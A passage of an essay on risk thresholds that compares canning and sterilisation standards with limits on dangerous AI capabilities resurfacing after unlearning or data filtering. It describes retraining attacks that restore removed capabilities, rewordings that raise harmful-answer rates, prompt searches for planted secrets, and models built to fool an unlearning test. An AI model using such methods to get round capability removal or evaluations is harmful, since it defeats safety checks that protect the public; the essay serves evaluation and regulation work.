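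Standards now allow some of this flexibility. The European standard lets a manufacturer ask regulators to accept a weaker level for a particular device. In the United States, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) revised its standard in 2011. A co-chair of the working group called the earlier version "very restrictive" in Infection Control Today's *Revised Standard Addresses Sterility Challenge for Manufacturers* (2011). Health Imaging's *AAMI releases revised sterility standard* reports that manufacturers could choose levels of one in 100,000, one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 for products that the usual treatment would damage, if they carried out a risk assessment. The current edition, *Sterilization of health care products* (2019), keeps a framework for choosing such alternatives.

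A weaker sterility requirement can make some products safer. If a device cannot survive the treatment needed to reduce its chance of contamination to one in a million, the manufacturer may have to sterilise the parts separately and assemble them in a clean room. Von Woedtke and Kramer put the usual chance of contamination from such assembly at about one in 1,000. Sterilising the finished device to one in 10,000 would be ten times better, but would not be allowed under a strict one-in-a-million limit. John Masefield, a veteran of the radiation sterilisation industry, made this argument to the trade magazine Orthopedic Design & Technology, and estimated that a level of one in 1,000 could cut radiation doses by 40 to 50 per cent. His industry would benefit from the change, but the comparison with clean-room assembly is sound. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by setting a limit on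 resurfacing that no removal method can meet, because developers might then leave the capability in place and rely on refusals.

### When people apply a good process badly

All of these figures assume that the cans or devices received the intended treatment. Pflug (2010), in *Science, Practice, and Human Errors in Controlling Clostridium botulinum in Heat-Preserved Food*, estimated that the chance of an operator failing to deliver the intended canning process is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 40, while the chance that the process is inadequate as designed is "probably less than" one in a million.

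The first figure is per container and the second is per retort load. If loads are about the same size and one load in 100 goes wrong, about one can in 100 was in such a load. Counted per can, operator failure is therefore still at least 10,000 times as common as design failure.

A design failure is more serious than an operator failure, though. A design failure means that the specified treatment does not control the bacterium. An operator failure means only that a load did not get the specified treatment, and a can from that load may have held no spores or received enough heat anyway. If most such cans were poisonous, canned food would have a far worse safety record.

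Even so, small errors can greatly increase the risk. If the temperature is 3 °C too low, each decimal reduction takes about twice as long, so the same 2.52 minutes achieve six reductions instead of twelve. For a can that started with 1,000 spores, the chance of a survivor rises from one in a billion to one in 1,000.

The overall risk for a can combines both kinds of failure:

chance of a survivor = (1 − q) × p + q × r

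where q is the share of cans that get the wrong treatment, p is the chance of a survivor after the right treatment and r is the chance after the wrong one. Suppose q is 1 in 100, p is one in a million and r is one in 1,000. The total is about 11 in a million. A perfect design, with p at zero, would lower it by only 9 per cent, while halving the number of operator errors would lower it by 45 per cent. Pflug likewise concludes that canners should concentrate on reducing human error.

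Rules for running the equipment seem to help. Pflug estimates that canneries that follow FDA regulations fail to deliver the required heat process with a probability between one in 10,000 and one in a million. His abstract gives no unit for this range, but if he is again counting retort loads, good procedures make operator failure at least 100 times rarer.

A sound process can go wrong in several ways. Licciardello describes a cannery that bought a new machine for filling cans with mushrooms. The machine packed them into a solid mass, which probably slowed the heat on its way to the centre, but the cannery kept its old heating schedule and *C. botulinum* turned up in the cans. In 1963, a faulty seal allowed tuna to become contaminated after heating.

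The best-documented recent case is a 2007 botulism outbreak that Juliao, Maslanka and colleagues (2013) traced to canned hot dog chili sauce from a factory in Georgia. Eight people fell ill and seven needed ventilators, but all survived. Two retorts at the factory had a broken cooling-water valve, faulty alarm lights and badly calibrated temperature devices. The outbreak was the first in the United States from a commercial cannery in more than 30 years, and the recall grew to about 111 million cans.

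Testing the product could easily have missed the problem. Of 23 swollen cans at the factory, 20 contained toxin, but unopened cans from patients' homes contained none, even though they came from the same lots as the cans that had made people ill. Juliao and colleagues suspect that only some of the cans had received too little heat. This is a good reason to judge the process instead, but then someone has to check the process properly. *Management problems cited in botulism case*, barfblog's summary of a news report, says that FDA inspectors had missed the faults five months earlier, as had Department of Agriculture inspectors who visited every week.

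AI developers could make the same kinds of mistakes. A company might reuse a list of filter terms on new training data that the list does not suit, as the mushroom cannery reused its heating schedule. It might accidentally leave one source of data unfiltered. A model with web access is like the can with the faulty seal, because dangerous information can get in after a successful removal. Anthropic also had a delivery failure, with a different safeguard, when its contractors' chats went without biological weapons filters for eleven months. A strict limit on how often a removal method fails would not prevent any of these failures. A standard would also have to require records showing that the developer applied the method to the model it is releasing, and new tests whenever the data or the training changes.

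### How far the comparison holds

Anderson and colleagues express food safety as a sum in powers of ten:

H₀ − R + I ≤ FSO

H₀ is the initial level of the hazard, R is the total reduction, I is any later increase, and FSO is the food safety objective, the highest level tolerable when someone eats the food. For a sealed can with 1,000 spores and twelve tenfold reductions, H₀ − R + I is 3 − 12 + 0 = −9, or one in a billion.

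Roughly, data filtering lowers H₀, unlearning adds to R, and retraining corresponds to I. Food makers can often keep I at zero, sometimes with acid or preservatives that stop surviving spores from growing. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers has similar control over I. With open weights, the people who download the model decide how large I will be, and they can undo most of what the developer achieved by lowering H₀ and raising R.

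The reduction term is also much less certain for AI models. A canner who doubles the heating time can expect about twice as many decimal reductions, because many laboratories have measured the rate at which spores die. None of the experiments described so far has produced anything like a D-value for capability removal, so a developer cannot use them to predict how much harder recovery becomes after twice as much unlearning. RMU, which retraining quickly undoes, is more like the treatments whose effect levels off.

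Canners have also relied on the same worst case for a century. Esty and Meyer looked for the most heat-resistant spores they could find, and the industry designed its process around them. That worst case applies only to heat. Anderson and colleagues warn that another bacterium, *Bacillus cereus*, withstands the sterilising chemical peroxyacetic acid better than *C. botulinum* does, so each new treatment needs its own search for the most resistant organism. Similarly, the attack that best defeats unlearning may not be the one that best defeats data filtering.

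The search for the worst case also has no natural end for AI models because, unlike spores, people who fail to restore a capability can try another method.

Without a reliable law for extrapolating, AI developers would do better to follow the last row of von Woedtke and Kramer's table than the one in a million level. For treatments other than heat, von Woedtke and Kramer would have manufacturers demonstrate at least five tenfold reductions, down to about one survivor per hundred objects, and extrapolate by only one more, to one in 1,000. For a removed capability, even that could be too much, because an attacker's chance of success can rise so steeply with budget that a test that stops at $5 of computing is a poor guide to the result at $50.

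## Whether a small enough probability may be ignored

The FDA and the EPA treat a cancer risk below one in a million as needing no action because they consider some risks too small to deserve attention. This idea is called de minimis, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Several philosophers and lawyers have concluded that it fails as a principle of rational choice. It works better as a way to save a regulator's time, though less well for removed capabilities than for food additives.

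### Two versions of the principle

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) define the principle as the view that people can ignore a sufficiently small risk, or at least treat it very differently from other risks. "Small" can refer to the probability alone, as in a 2002 article by Peterson that they discuss, or to the expected harm, as Fiksel proposed in 1985.

"Ignore" is ambiguous too. Normally, the value of an option depends on both what happens if things go wrong and what happens if they don't:

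value = P × (value if the bad outcome happens) + (1 − P) × (value if it does not)

Under the strong version of the principle, a decision-maker treats P as zero whenever it is below a threshold, so the first term disappears. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, gives the example of American engineers who designed many levees for the "100-year flood", which has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded each year, and left larger floods out of the design. Under the weak version, the risk still counts, but a regulator spends no effort on it. Whipple (1986), in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, prefers to think of such risks as "of too low a priority to regulate" rather than as acceptable.

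Lundgren and Stefánsson argue against the strong version with an example. A committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical with a very small chance of giving a child cancer. If that chance is below the threshold, the strong version implies that the paints are equally good, although the harmless paint is never worse and sometimes better. A defender could let ignored risks break ties, but if the harmless paint cost a penny more, there would be no tie to break, and the strong version would imply that the other paint is better.

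The weak version avoids this problem. An inspector may have more important work than investigating the paint, but the committee should still buy the harmless one. Similarly, if one more filtering pass would make a removed capability slightly less likely to return and had no drawbacks, the developer should run it even if no regulator would require it.

### Where to draw the line

Peterson considered three ways to define a negligible risk and rejected them all. One is to compare the risk with natural ones. Weinberg, in *Science and Its Limits*, argues that people need not worry about an artificial exposure that is small compared with a natural one, since humanity has survived the natural exposure and nobody could ever measure the effect of the addition. For radiation, he cites a level of about 20 millirems a year, roughly the variation in the natural background. But some natural hazards, such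 as radon gas, are not negligible, and some hazards have no natural counterpart. Engineered epidemics have a natural counterpart, but it is a poor benchmark because natural epidemics have killed millions of people.

Another approach is to ignore harms that nobody could later detect. Hansson, a philosopher of risk, objected that detectability depends on how common the harm was beforehand. If a substance adds 0.5 percentage points to a risk of death that was about zero, investigators can identify the victims, but if it adds the same amount to a risk of 10 per cent, they cannot distinguish the extra deaths from random variation.

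The remaining option is to set a numerical threshold. Peterson asks why anyone should ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. He concludes that the boundary is vague, like that of many ordinary words, but that there are still clear cases on each side. A legislator can reply that speed limits are also arbitrary but still useful. Adler accepts that officials may need sharper rules than morality provides, but points out that a speeding driver is easier to catch than a regulator who has misjudged a risk, because experts can disagree about the correct estimate.

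Lundgren and Stefánsson add that no probability threshold, precise or vague, works in every case. For example, a one-in-a-trillion lifetime risk of death would kill about 100 million people in an imaginary world of 10²⁰, yet Peterson thought nobody would doubt that such a risk is negligible.

The philosopher Martin Smith has tried to save the de minimis principle by letting us ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, rather than improbable enough. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, give three arguments against this version too. Even if it worked, it would justify ignoring little of the risk here, because it is not abnormal for someone to retrain a model that anyone can download.

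### Many small risks, and one risk in many pieces

The oldest objection to the principle is that ignored risks add up:

1. Each of several hundred risks is below the line.
2. A regulator may ignore any risk below the line, whatever else it has ignored.
3. It may therefore ignore all of them.
4. Their total may be far above the line.

Whipple, who is sympathetic to de minimis levels, raises this problem himself. He imagines drinking water with hundreds of chemicals, none of which poses a cancer risk above 1 in 10 million a year. With 300 chemicals at that level, the total risk would be 3 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 480 over 70 years.

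He replies by giving up the second premise. A regulator can set one level for all the substances in the water together, or, where there are many, a stricter level for each. He notes that proposed levels for radiation are typically higher than the FDA's for food additives because there are far fewer sources of radiation. This works if the regulator knows roughly how many sources to expect. If it were willing to ignore a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, it could allow 100 open-weight models a risk of one in a million each, but it cannot know whether developers will publish 100 models or 5,000.

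A related objection concerns moral theories that permit acting against someone if the probability that they are innocent is low enough. Acting against many such people makes it likely that at least one is innocent. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that rights belong to individuals, so each person's case has to be judged separately and the total risk across people doesn't matter. This argument might excuse pollution that imposes a small risk on each of many people, but it doesn't excuse the risks in the drinking water example, where all 300 fall on the same person.

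The second objection runs the other way, by dividing one large risk into small ones. Lundgren and Stefánsson present it as a dilemma:

1. How small a risk must be to count as negligible depends on how many people the decision covers.
2. Officials can split a decision that covers many people into decisions that cover a few people each.
3. Each of these may then fall below the line, even if someone is almost certain to die as a result of them all.
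4. An almost certain death is not negligible, so officials must apply the line to the whole population over time.
5. Nobody can do that, because it requires knowing about every other risk, including those that future decisions will create.

Suppose 10 million people live in 1,000 towns of equal size, and each person has a one in a million chance of dying from a new chemical. In any one town, there is about a 1 per cent chance that anyone dies, and its council might reasonably ignore the risk. Across the country, however, ten people will die on average, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

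The fifth premise is the weakest, because it counts against any method that tries to take total risk into account, including ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and regulators manage with approximations. But it is a stronger objection to the de minimis principle than to its rivals, because the principle's main attraction is that it saves work. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, reached the milder conclusion that ignoring small risks is usually helpful or harmless, but that the level of risk a regulator sets can sometimes differ greatly from the level people experience. Aven and Seif have also defended the principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022).

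A developer could divide a model's risk by copy, user, month or version, which is one more reason to set a single limit for a whole family of models over a fixed period. Risk divided among developers is harder to deal with, because only someone who can see all their releases can add it up.

### The size of the harm and the number of people

A threshold on probability alone ignores how bad the outcome would be. It must treat a one in 10 million chance of a sprained ankle the same as a one in 10 million chance of a war, though any sensible person would do far more to avoid the war. Fiksel's version fixes this by setting the threshold on expected harm. If the threshold is 0.001 expected deaths, a one in 10 million chance of killing one person is far below it, but the same chance of killing a million people is far above it, at 0.1 expected deaths. The regulator then has to estimate the harm as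 well as the probability. Lundgren and Stefánsson also point out that their objections to probability thresholds apply equally to thresholds on expected harm.

A limit on individual risk has a similar flaw, because it ignores how many people are exposed. *Against "Individual Risk"* (Adler 2005) describes three imaginary hazards that each expose every affected person to a one in a million risk of death. A rule based only on individual risk would treat all three alike. The last two columns are calculated from the number of people exposed.

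| Hazard | People exposed | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated waste dump | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Workplace chemical | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| Chemical in drinking water | 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

Adler thinks regulators should use a measure that reflects the number of people exposed. Whipple partly agrees. He considers individual limits appropriate where people face relatively high risks, but says they can misdirect resources when a great many people face a small risk.

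A rule based only on totals would have the opposite fault. *Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (2024) discusses a case in which 1,000 people each face a risk of 1 in 100, and removing it would cost 100 million other people $1 each. If the risk is of death, the policy would save ten lives at $10 million each, and a traditional cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Finkel and Johnson argue that an intolerable risk to a few people should outweigh trivial costs to many. Their case is a good reason to keep a limit on individual risk as well as on total risk. But trivial costs also add up, and a hundred such policies a year would cost each payer $100.

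### The case for ignoring something

Adler does not think an ideally rational decision-maker would use a de minimis threshold. But such a decision-maker would have to assign a probability to every possible history of the world, which no human can do. Even a careful analyst leaves out most possibilities. For instance, infinitely many curves might relate a chemical's dose to its effects, and an analyst compares only a handful. So a regulator that claimed to consider every possibility would be mistaken.

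Regulators also have limited money. Suppose that a full review of a chemical costs $1 million, a quick screen costs $50,000, and 80 of 100 chemicals pass the screen. Screening all 100 and fully reviewing the other 20 costs $25 million, compared with $100 million for reviewing every one. Whipple notes that a rule for ignoring small risks is particularly useful to an agency that must by law regulate a whole class of substances but lacks the resources to deal with the least important ones. The rule also gives companies a clear target. Weinberg thinks that without some agreed level, the disputes would go on forever and benefit only the lawyers.

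Similarly, in ethics, if it were wrong to do anything that might kill someone unless the benefit justified the death, nearly everything would be wrong. Ignoring risks below some threshold might avoid this, but Adler observes that a threshold of one in a million might be too strict even to permit driving.

Adler concludes that some de minimis tests are probably justified, but that nobody has a good method for telling which. To find out whether such a test is worth using, a decision-maker would have to compare its results with those of the full calculation, which takes more work than doing the full calculation alone.

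Nobody can estimate very small probabilities well, but this is a reason to ignore them only if the errors mostly exaggerate the risk. Whipple says that de minimis levels generally apply to risks that people believe they have estimated conservatively, and the FDA's straight line from high doses to zero was meant to be conservative. Estimates for removed capabilities tend to understate the risk, because testers can miss an attack that works. Hansson (2004) argues more generally in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that when experts calculate a very small risk, the chance that they are wrong may matter more than the risk itself.

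A screen must also be cheap to save money. The FDA can exempt a packaging chemical by looking at its concentration in the diet. Nobody has an equally simple way to show that a removed capability has less than a one in a million chance of returning, and the attempt would be the most expensive part of the review. A regulator would do better to screen for something easier to observe, such as whether a model would be too weak to help an attacker even with the capability fully restored. Most small models might be exempted this way, and the regulator could spend its time on the rest.

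### Two risks with the same expected deaths

A food additive that gave everyone in a country of 300 million people a one in a million lifetime risk of fatal cancer would kill about 300 of them, or roughly four a year over 70 years. We can compare this with a one in a million chance, over the same 70 years, of a single event that kills all 300 million people.

Both cases have 300 expected deaths and a one-in-a-million risk to each person, so a limit on either measure treats the two cases the same. A threshold on the probability of the outcome treats them differently, but it gives priority to the wrong one. Under that threshold, the regulator must act on the additive, because it is almost certain to kill somebody, but may ignore the destruction of the country, because it is so improbable.

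One argument for treating the two risks alike is that every death matters equally and each person is equally likely to die under either. A regulator who gave extra weight to the catastrophe might spend money on it that could have saved more people, on average, if spent on preventing cancer. One could even argue for dealing with the additive first, because removing it will almost certainly save lives, whereas the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen even if nothing is done.

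On the other hand, counting deaths leaves out much of what a catastrophe would destroy. When 300 people die over 70 years, their families grieve, but hospitals, farms and schools keep working. If everyone dies, the country's institutions and all its future generations are lost too. The catastrophe would also kill people of all ages, whereas cancer mainly kills the old, so each death would take away more years of life on average. These are reasons to think the catastrophe's expected harm is greater even though the expected deaths are equal, so a regulator can accept them and still use expected harm as the measure.

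Another difference is that regulators can learn from mistakes about the additive. If it turns out to be ten times as dangerous as anyone thought, they can ban it once new evidence appears, much as the EPA tightened its limits on ethylene oxide. Nobody would survive the catastrophe to revise the estimate.

Some decision theorists worry that if improbable disasters count in full, they will dominate every decision. Lundgren and Stefánsson set aside the puzzles behind this worry, such as the St. Petersburg game (a bet with an infinite expected payoff), partly because infinite sequences have little practical relevance. The problem is smaller with finite numbers. A one in a trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which a busy regulator could ignore. The problem returns if the regulator also counts the people who would have been born later, because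 there could be vastly more of them.

The arguments for treating the catastrophe as worse seem stronger. If they are right, a limit for AI models that could help start an epidemic would have to be stricter than the FDA's, even after converting both to expected deaths. The FDA called a risk of one in a million insignificant, although it could mean about 225 extra cancers. Anyone who agrees with the FDA but would not ignore a one in a million chance of losing the whole country must be considering more than expected deaths.

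### Who may accept a risk for other people

It matters who takes a risk and who agreed to it, as well as how large it is. Adler considers someone who plays Russian roulette with another person, for thrills, using a bomb that has a one in 10 million chance of exploding. If the bomb goes off, few people would deny that the victim was wronged, even though the explosion was so unlikely.

Some philosophers, including David McCarthy, whose view Adler discusses, think that imposing even a very small risk of death on another person needs a justification, which large enough benefits can provide. In Adler's example, a factory saves $70 million a year by using a dirtier process that is expected to kill ten people a year. If each death counts as a loss of $6 million, the benefits are only 7/6 of the harm, which Adler thinks is too little to justify killing people. If the factory cut the expected deaths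 by a factor of 100 and still saved $70 million, the ratio would be 700/6, which might be enough. If the savings also fell by a factor of 100, the ratio would return to 7/6 and the process would still be wrong, even though the risk to each person would now be very low. By this reasoning, a developer cannot defend the residual risk of a removed capability just by showing that it is small. The developer also has to say what people would lose if it removed the capability more thoroughly or did not publish the model.

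The usual defence of high risks at work, that workers consent because they know about the danger, can leave and receive higher pay, fails for most of the people whom an open-weight model might endanger. They may never have heard of the model, they cannot move away from an epidemic, and nobody pays them for the risk. This defence applies best to the developer's own staff, who choose to work there and are well paid.

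Compensation does not solve the problem either. Nobody can compensate a person after their death, so any compensation has to come earlier. One suggestion is that people who impose similar risks on one another, as drivers do, have already compensated each other. Adler replies that the benefit of being able to drive compensates drivers, and that sharing a risk equally does not compensate someone who gains nothing from it. For a model, compensation then depends on what each exposed person gains from its release. A programmer who uses it every day may gain a great deal. A farmer without an internet connection might benefit indirectly, for example through better medicines, but bears the same risk from an epidemic.

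Weinberg proposes that society pay for very rare accidents as it does for natural disasters. For nuclear power, he suggests treating accidents with an estimated probability below about one in a billion a year as acts of God, with Congress responsible for damages above a set amount. This approach would suit AI models badly. Restoring a capability to build a weapon is a deliberate act, and the promise of public money would weaken the developer's reason to prevent it. A government might also be unable to pay after a disaster that killed much of its population.

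Asking everyone for consent is impossible, and giving everyone a veto would stop almost all technology, so someone has to decide on other people's behalf. Experts often claim this role by arguing that the public is ignorant. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) argues that ordinary people are often more rational about imposed risks than experts recognise. She thinks that how much people should fear a hazard depends on how fairly the risk is distributed, as well as on its chance of killing them. She also regrets widespread ignorance of science, so her argument does not commit her to accepting every public fear.

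There is some evidence of what risk the public would accept. According to *Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, the answers Finkel and Johnson got from people support one in a million as a de minimis level. This is better than a number chosen by officials alone, but people who would ignore a one-in-a-million risk to themselves may not ignore a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together.

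Whipple recommends calling small risks low priorities partly because this avoids the question "acceptable to whom?" That is reasonable when a public agency with a long list of dangers sets the priorities. It is much less reasonable when a company does so for its own product, because the company receives the profits while other people bear most of the risk. A regulator has a better claim to decide, since voters can replace the government that appointed it, but that claim extends only to its own country. If the United States allowed the release of a model that someone later used to start an epidemic, people in Lagos and Jakarta would face the disease without having had a vote in choosing that government.

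## What tests can and cannot show about a small probability

A regulator that has set a limit on risk still needs evidence that a particular model meets it. The obvious evidence is a record of attempts to restore the removed capability, all of which failed. For a limit of one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success, and those attempts would have to be a random sample of the ones attackers will make. Running that many attempts is expensive, and nobody knows how to obtain such a sample.

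### The rule of three

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of restoring the capability, and that attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failures, a tester can ask how large p would have to be to make such a clean record surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5 per cent, then

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

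The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is, in that someone who always uses the rule will set the bound too low at most one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this model's p is below the bound.

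The table gives the number of clean trials needed to support each claim, and the total cost if each trial is a retraining run at $50, the estimated cost of undoing O'Brien and colleagues' data filter.

| Claim about each attempt | Clean trials needed | Cost at $50 a run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 per cent | 300 | $15,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $1.5 million |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | $150 million |

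A single success among the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need 4.7 million trials instead of three million.

Prompts are much cheaper to test than retraining runs, but small samples of prompts miss a lot too. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted made-up passwords in two Qwen3 models and trained the models to refuse to reveal them. They then tried all 4,096 prompts that they could build from a fixed set of phrases. If a tester had picked 256 of those prompts at random and seen no leak, up to 46 of the 4,096 could still have leaked at 95 per cent confidence. (The rule of three gives 48.)

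Because they had tried every prompt, they could also calculate how often a random sample would miss every leak. In 30 cases a model leaked its password in response to at least one prompt, and a random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in about 41 per cent of those cases. Most of the misses came from cases with seven leaking prompts or fewer. When only one prompt leaks, a tester needs to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Steering the search towards phrases that had already worked found many more leaks in total, but it missed every leak in about as many cases, because it has no successful phrases to use until it finds the first leak.

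### Why attackers are not a random sample

The rule of three applies to future attempts only if they resemble the tested ones, and they may not, because attackers choose methods that work.

Rewording a question can greatly change the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a separate model to reword harmful questions without trying to get around refusals. For a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to the original wording about 5 times in a trillion, and to the most effective of 25 rewordings about 1.5 times in 1,000. Only the second estimate is large enough to check easily by direct testing. A tester could put the original question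 to Phi-4 three million times, see no harmful answer and report a risk below one in a million, while someone who happened to use the other wording would get a harmful answer after about 700 tries on average.

Any probability of this kind therefore describes how a model behaves on a particular set of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure so that others could reproduce the set exactly. Their estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts, and they warn against reading the figures as estimates of how often the behaviour happens in real use.

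Attempts by one team are also rarely independent, because the team's members share tools, habits and blind spots. For example, *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing the best of several unlearned models. In 45 trials, the procedure never chose a model that merely suppressed the knowledge. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on its error rate would be 6.4 per cent. But the trials used only nine base models. If trials on the same base model tend to give the same result, there are effectively only nine independent trials, and the bound rises to 28.3 per cent.

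The same thing could happen with retraining. Suppose a team makes 300 runs using only three recipes, and runs of the same recipe differ only in their random seed. If the seed hardly affects the result, the team has made about three independent trials, and three clean trials support only the claim that p is below 63 per cent.

A better attack may also appear after the test. If a is the chance that someone will publish a method that reliably works, and p is the chance of success without it, then

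chance of recovery = a + (1 − a) × p

If a is 10 per cent, the total is still about 10 per cent after three million clean trials, because the trials reduce only p. The rescaling attack that Rosati and colleagues used on filtered models was of this sort, though it recovered only part of the lost score.

### Budgets that nobody tested

O'Brien and colleagues stopped their attacks after about 10,000 steps. Such a test cannot distinguish a capability that would return at 12,000 steps from one that would never return. A tester should therefore report "no return within 10,000 steps" instead of "no return", just as a laboratory reports a residue as below its instrument's limit of detection.

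Testers can check a test by running it on many models that still have the capability, much as chemists check theirs on meat spiked with the substance they are looking for. The proportion of these models that the test catches is its sensitivity. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a clean result means the capability is gone or the test missed it.

### Comparing a model with one that never learned

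Yang and Yeung measured the sensitivity of their test. They trained nine small language models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. For each model, they trained a reference model on the same text without the facts to be forgotten. They then applied several unlearning methods, producing 820 unlearned models to judge.

Their main test checks whether the forgotten facts are easier for a model than similar invented facts it never saw, using wordings that appeared in neither the training nor the unlearning. Suppose there are 4 forgotten facts and 16 unseen ones. The strongest possible sign of leftover knowledge is that the 4 forgotten facts are the 4 easiest of the 20. Since there are 4,845 ways to choose 4 facts from 20, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 4,845. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this extreme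 if no knowledge were left, so it can never fall below about 0.0002 here, however much knowledge the model retains.

With only 4 unseen facts, there are 70 ways to choose, so the p-value can't fall below 0.014. Yang and Yeung were judging up to 20 models at a time, so they needed a p-value of about 0.0025 to exclude even the worst one. The smaller test therefore could not exclude any model, and all 820 passed. With 16 unseen facts, the test excluded 498 of them. If a developer reported only that its model had passed the smaller test, the report would be true but would provide no information about the model.

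More unseen facts would allow stronger evidence. With 68, the smallest possible p-value would be just under one in a million. But that p-value would measure the strength of the evidence that one model retains some knowledge, not the chance that an attacker could recover the rest.

The larger test caught all 45 models that still had all the facts they were supposed to forget, and it correctly passed the reference model in 44 of 45 cases. It did worse against deliberate attempts to fool it. Yang and Yeung built models that sent any question about a supposedly forgotten subject to an older copy that had never learned it, and the test caught 35 of 45. They also took models with all their knowledge intact and lowered the scores of the supposedly forgotten answers by a fixed amount. In 12 of 45 cases, these models passed every check that relied on questions alone. Yang and Yeung note that such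 a model relearns the facts instantly, so a retraining test would expose it.

Passing the test also does not prove that a model has lost the facts. Of the 322 models that the test did not exclude, only 28 per cent were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned them. The rest passed only because there was no clear evidence that they retained the facts.

Yang and Yeung therefore added stricter conditions for a certificate. They first tried fixed limits on how much a model could be damaged, but the reference model itself met them in only 1 of 45 cases. They then based the limits on how much independently trained reference models differ from one another. Under the new limits, 38 of the 820 models earned a certificate. In 30 of the 45 cases, no model qualified and the result was "uncertified".

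The option to give that answer is the scheme's most useful feature, since a regulator who must choose between pass and fail will sometimes pass a model on almost no evidence. A weakness of the new limits is that certificates are easier to get where reference models differ a lot from each other, because the tolerance is wider. The Qwen family had the widest tolerance and received 29 of the 38 certificates. When Yang and Yeung applied the narrowest tolerance to every family, only 4 models qualified.

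The method also needs facts that a model could not infer from its other training. On TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark, a model that had never seen the forgotten facts could still largely infer them, and the test excluded every candidate. Models may be able to infer much of dangerous biology too, because it overlaps with textbook biology that nobody wants to remove.

### Finding one leak and ruling out all of them

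Anyone can check a demonstrated leak by entering the prompt and seeing whether the model reveals the secret, but certifying that there is no leak requires ruling out every prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts, so testers cannot try them all.

Feng and Stiller proved that no fast method can certify, for every model, that no prompt makes it leak a secret, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. They describe a program that reveals a secret exactly when the prompt solves a given logic puzzle. Certifying that this program never leaks means proving that the puzzle has no solution, so a fast method that worked for every model would also solve every puzzle of this type quickly, which would mean that P = NP. When a model picks its words partly at random, certifying that no prompt leaks with more than a set probability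 is harder still, because checking even one prompt requires adding up the probabilities of all the answers that leak.

These results describe the worst case, so a particular model might be easy to certify. Feng and Stiller identify one easy type, in which the early layers process only short stretches of text and a single attention unit then combines them. Adding a second layer that processes the whole text makes certification hard again, and ordinary chatbots have dozens of such layers. A filter that replaces any leaking answer with a harmless one also gives a guarantee without checking the prompts, but users of an open-weight model can switch it off.

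Even after testers check every prompt, the results can change when the model is run differently. When Feng and Stiller ran the same 4,096 prompts through the same model in groups of eight instead of one at a time, 342 results changed, and one previously safe password leaked. People who download a model choose their own hardware and software, so a tester can certify only the conditions tested. Ruling out every possible retraining run would be even harder, since an attacker can vary the training text and settings as well as the prompt.

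### What certified unlearning guarantees

Another approach is to prove something about the unlearning method, so that nobody has to test for every leak. Certified unlearning borrows its guarantee from differential privacy, a mathematical definition of how little a result may depend on one person's data. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, use this definition: for every set O of possible models,

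Pr[unlearned model is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in O] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The retrained model is one trained without the forgotten data and then put through the same unlearning procedure with nothing to forget. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two apart.

The guarantee is strong because O can be any set, including the set of models whose dangerous capability an attacker could restore with $50 of retraining. An unlearned model is therefore hardly more likely to be in that set than a model never trained on the data.

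For a limit on resurfacing, however, the guarantee has three gaps:

- It compares the model only with a retrained one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models without most of the dangerous text, and about $50 of retraining may be enough to restore what was missing. If nearly every retrained model is that easy to restore, the unlearned model can be too.
- It covers only the documents on the list. A model can still learn the same facts from a document that the developer overlooked, or infer them from permitted ones.
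- The δ term can swamp a small limit. Suppose a retrained model has a one in a million chance of showing the capability, ε is 0.5 and δ is 1 in 100,000. The bound for the unlearned model is then about 12 in a million, and 10 of those come from δ.

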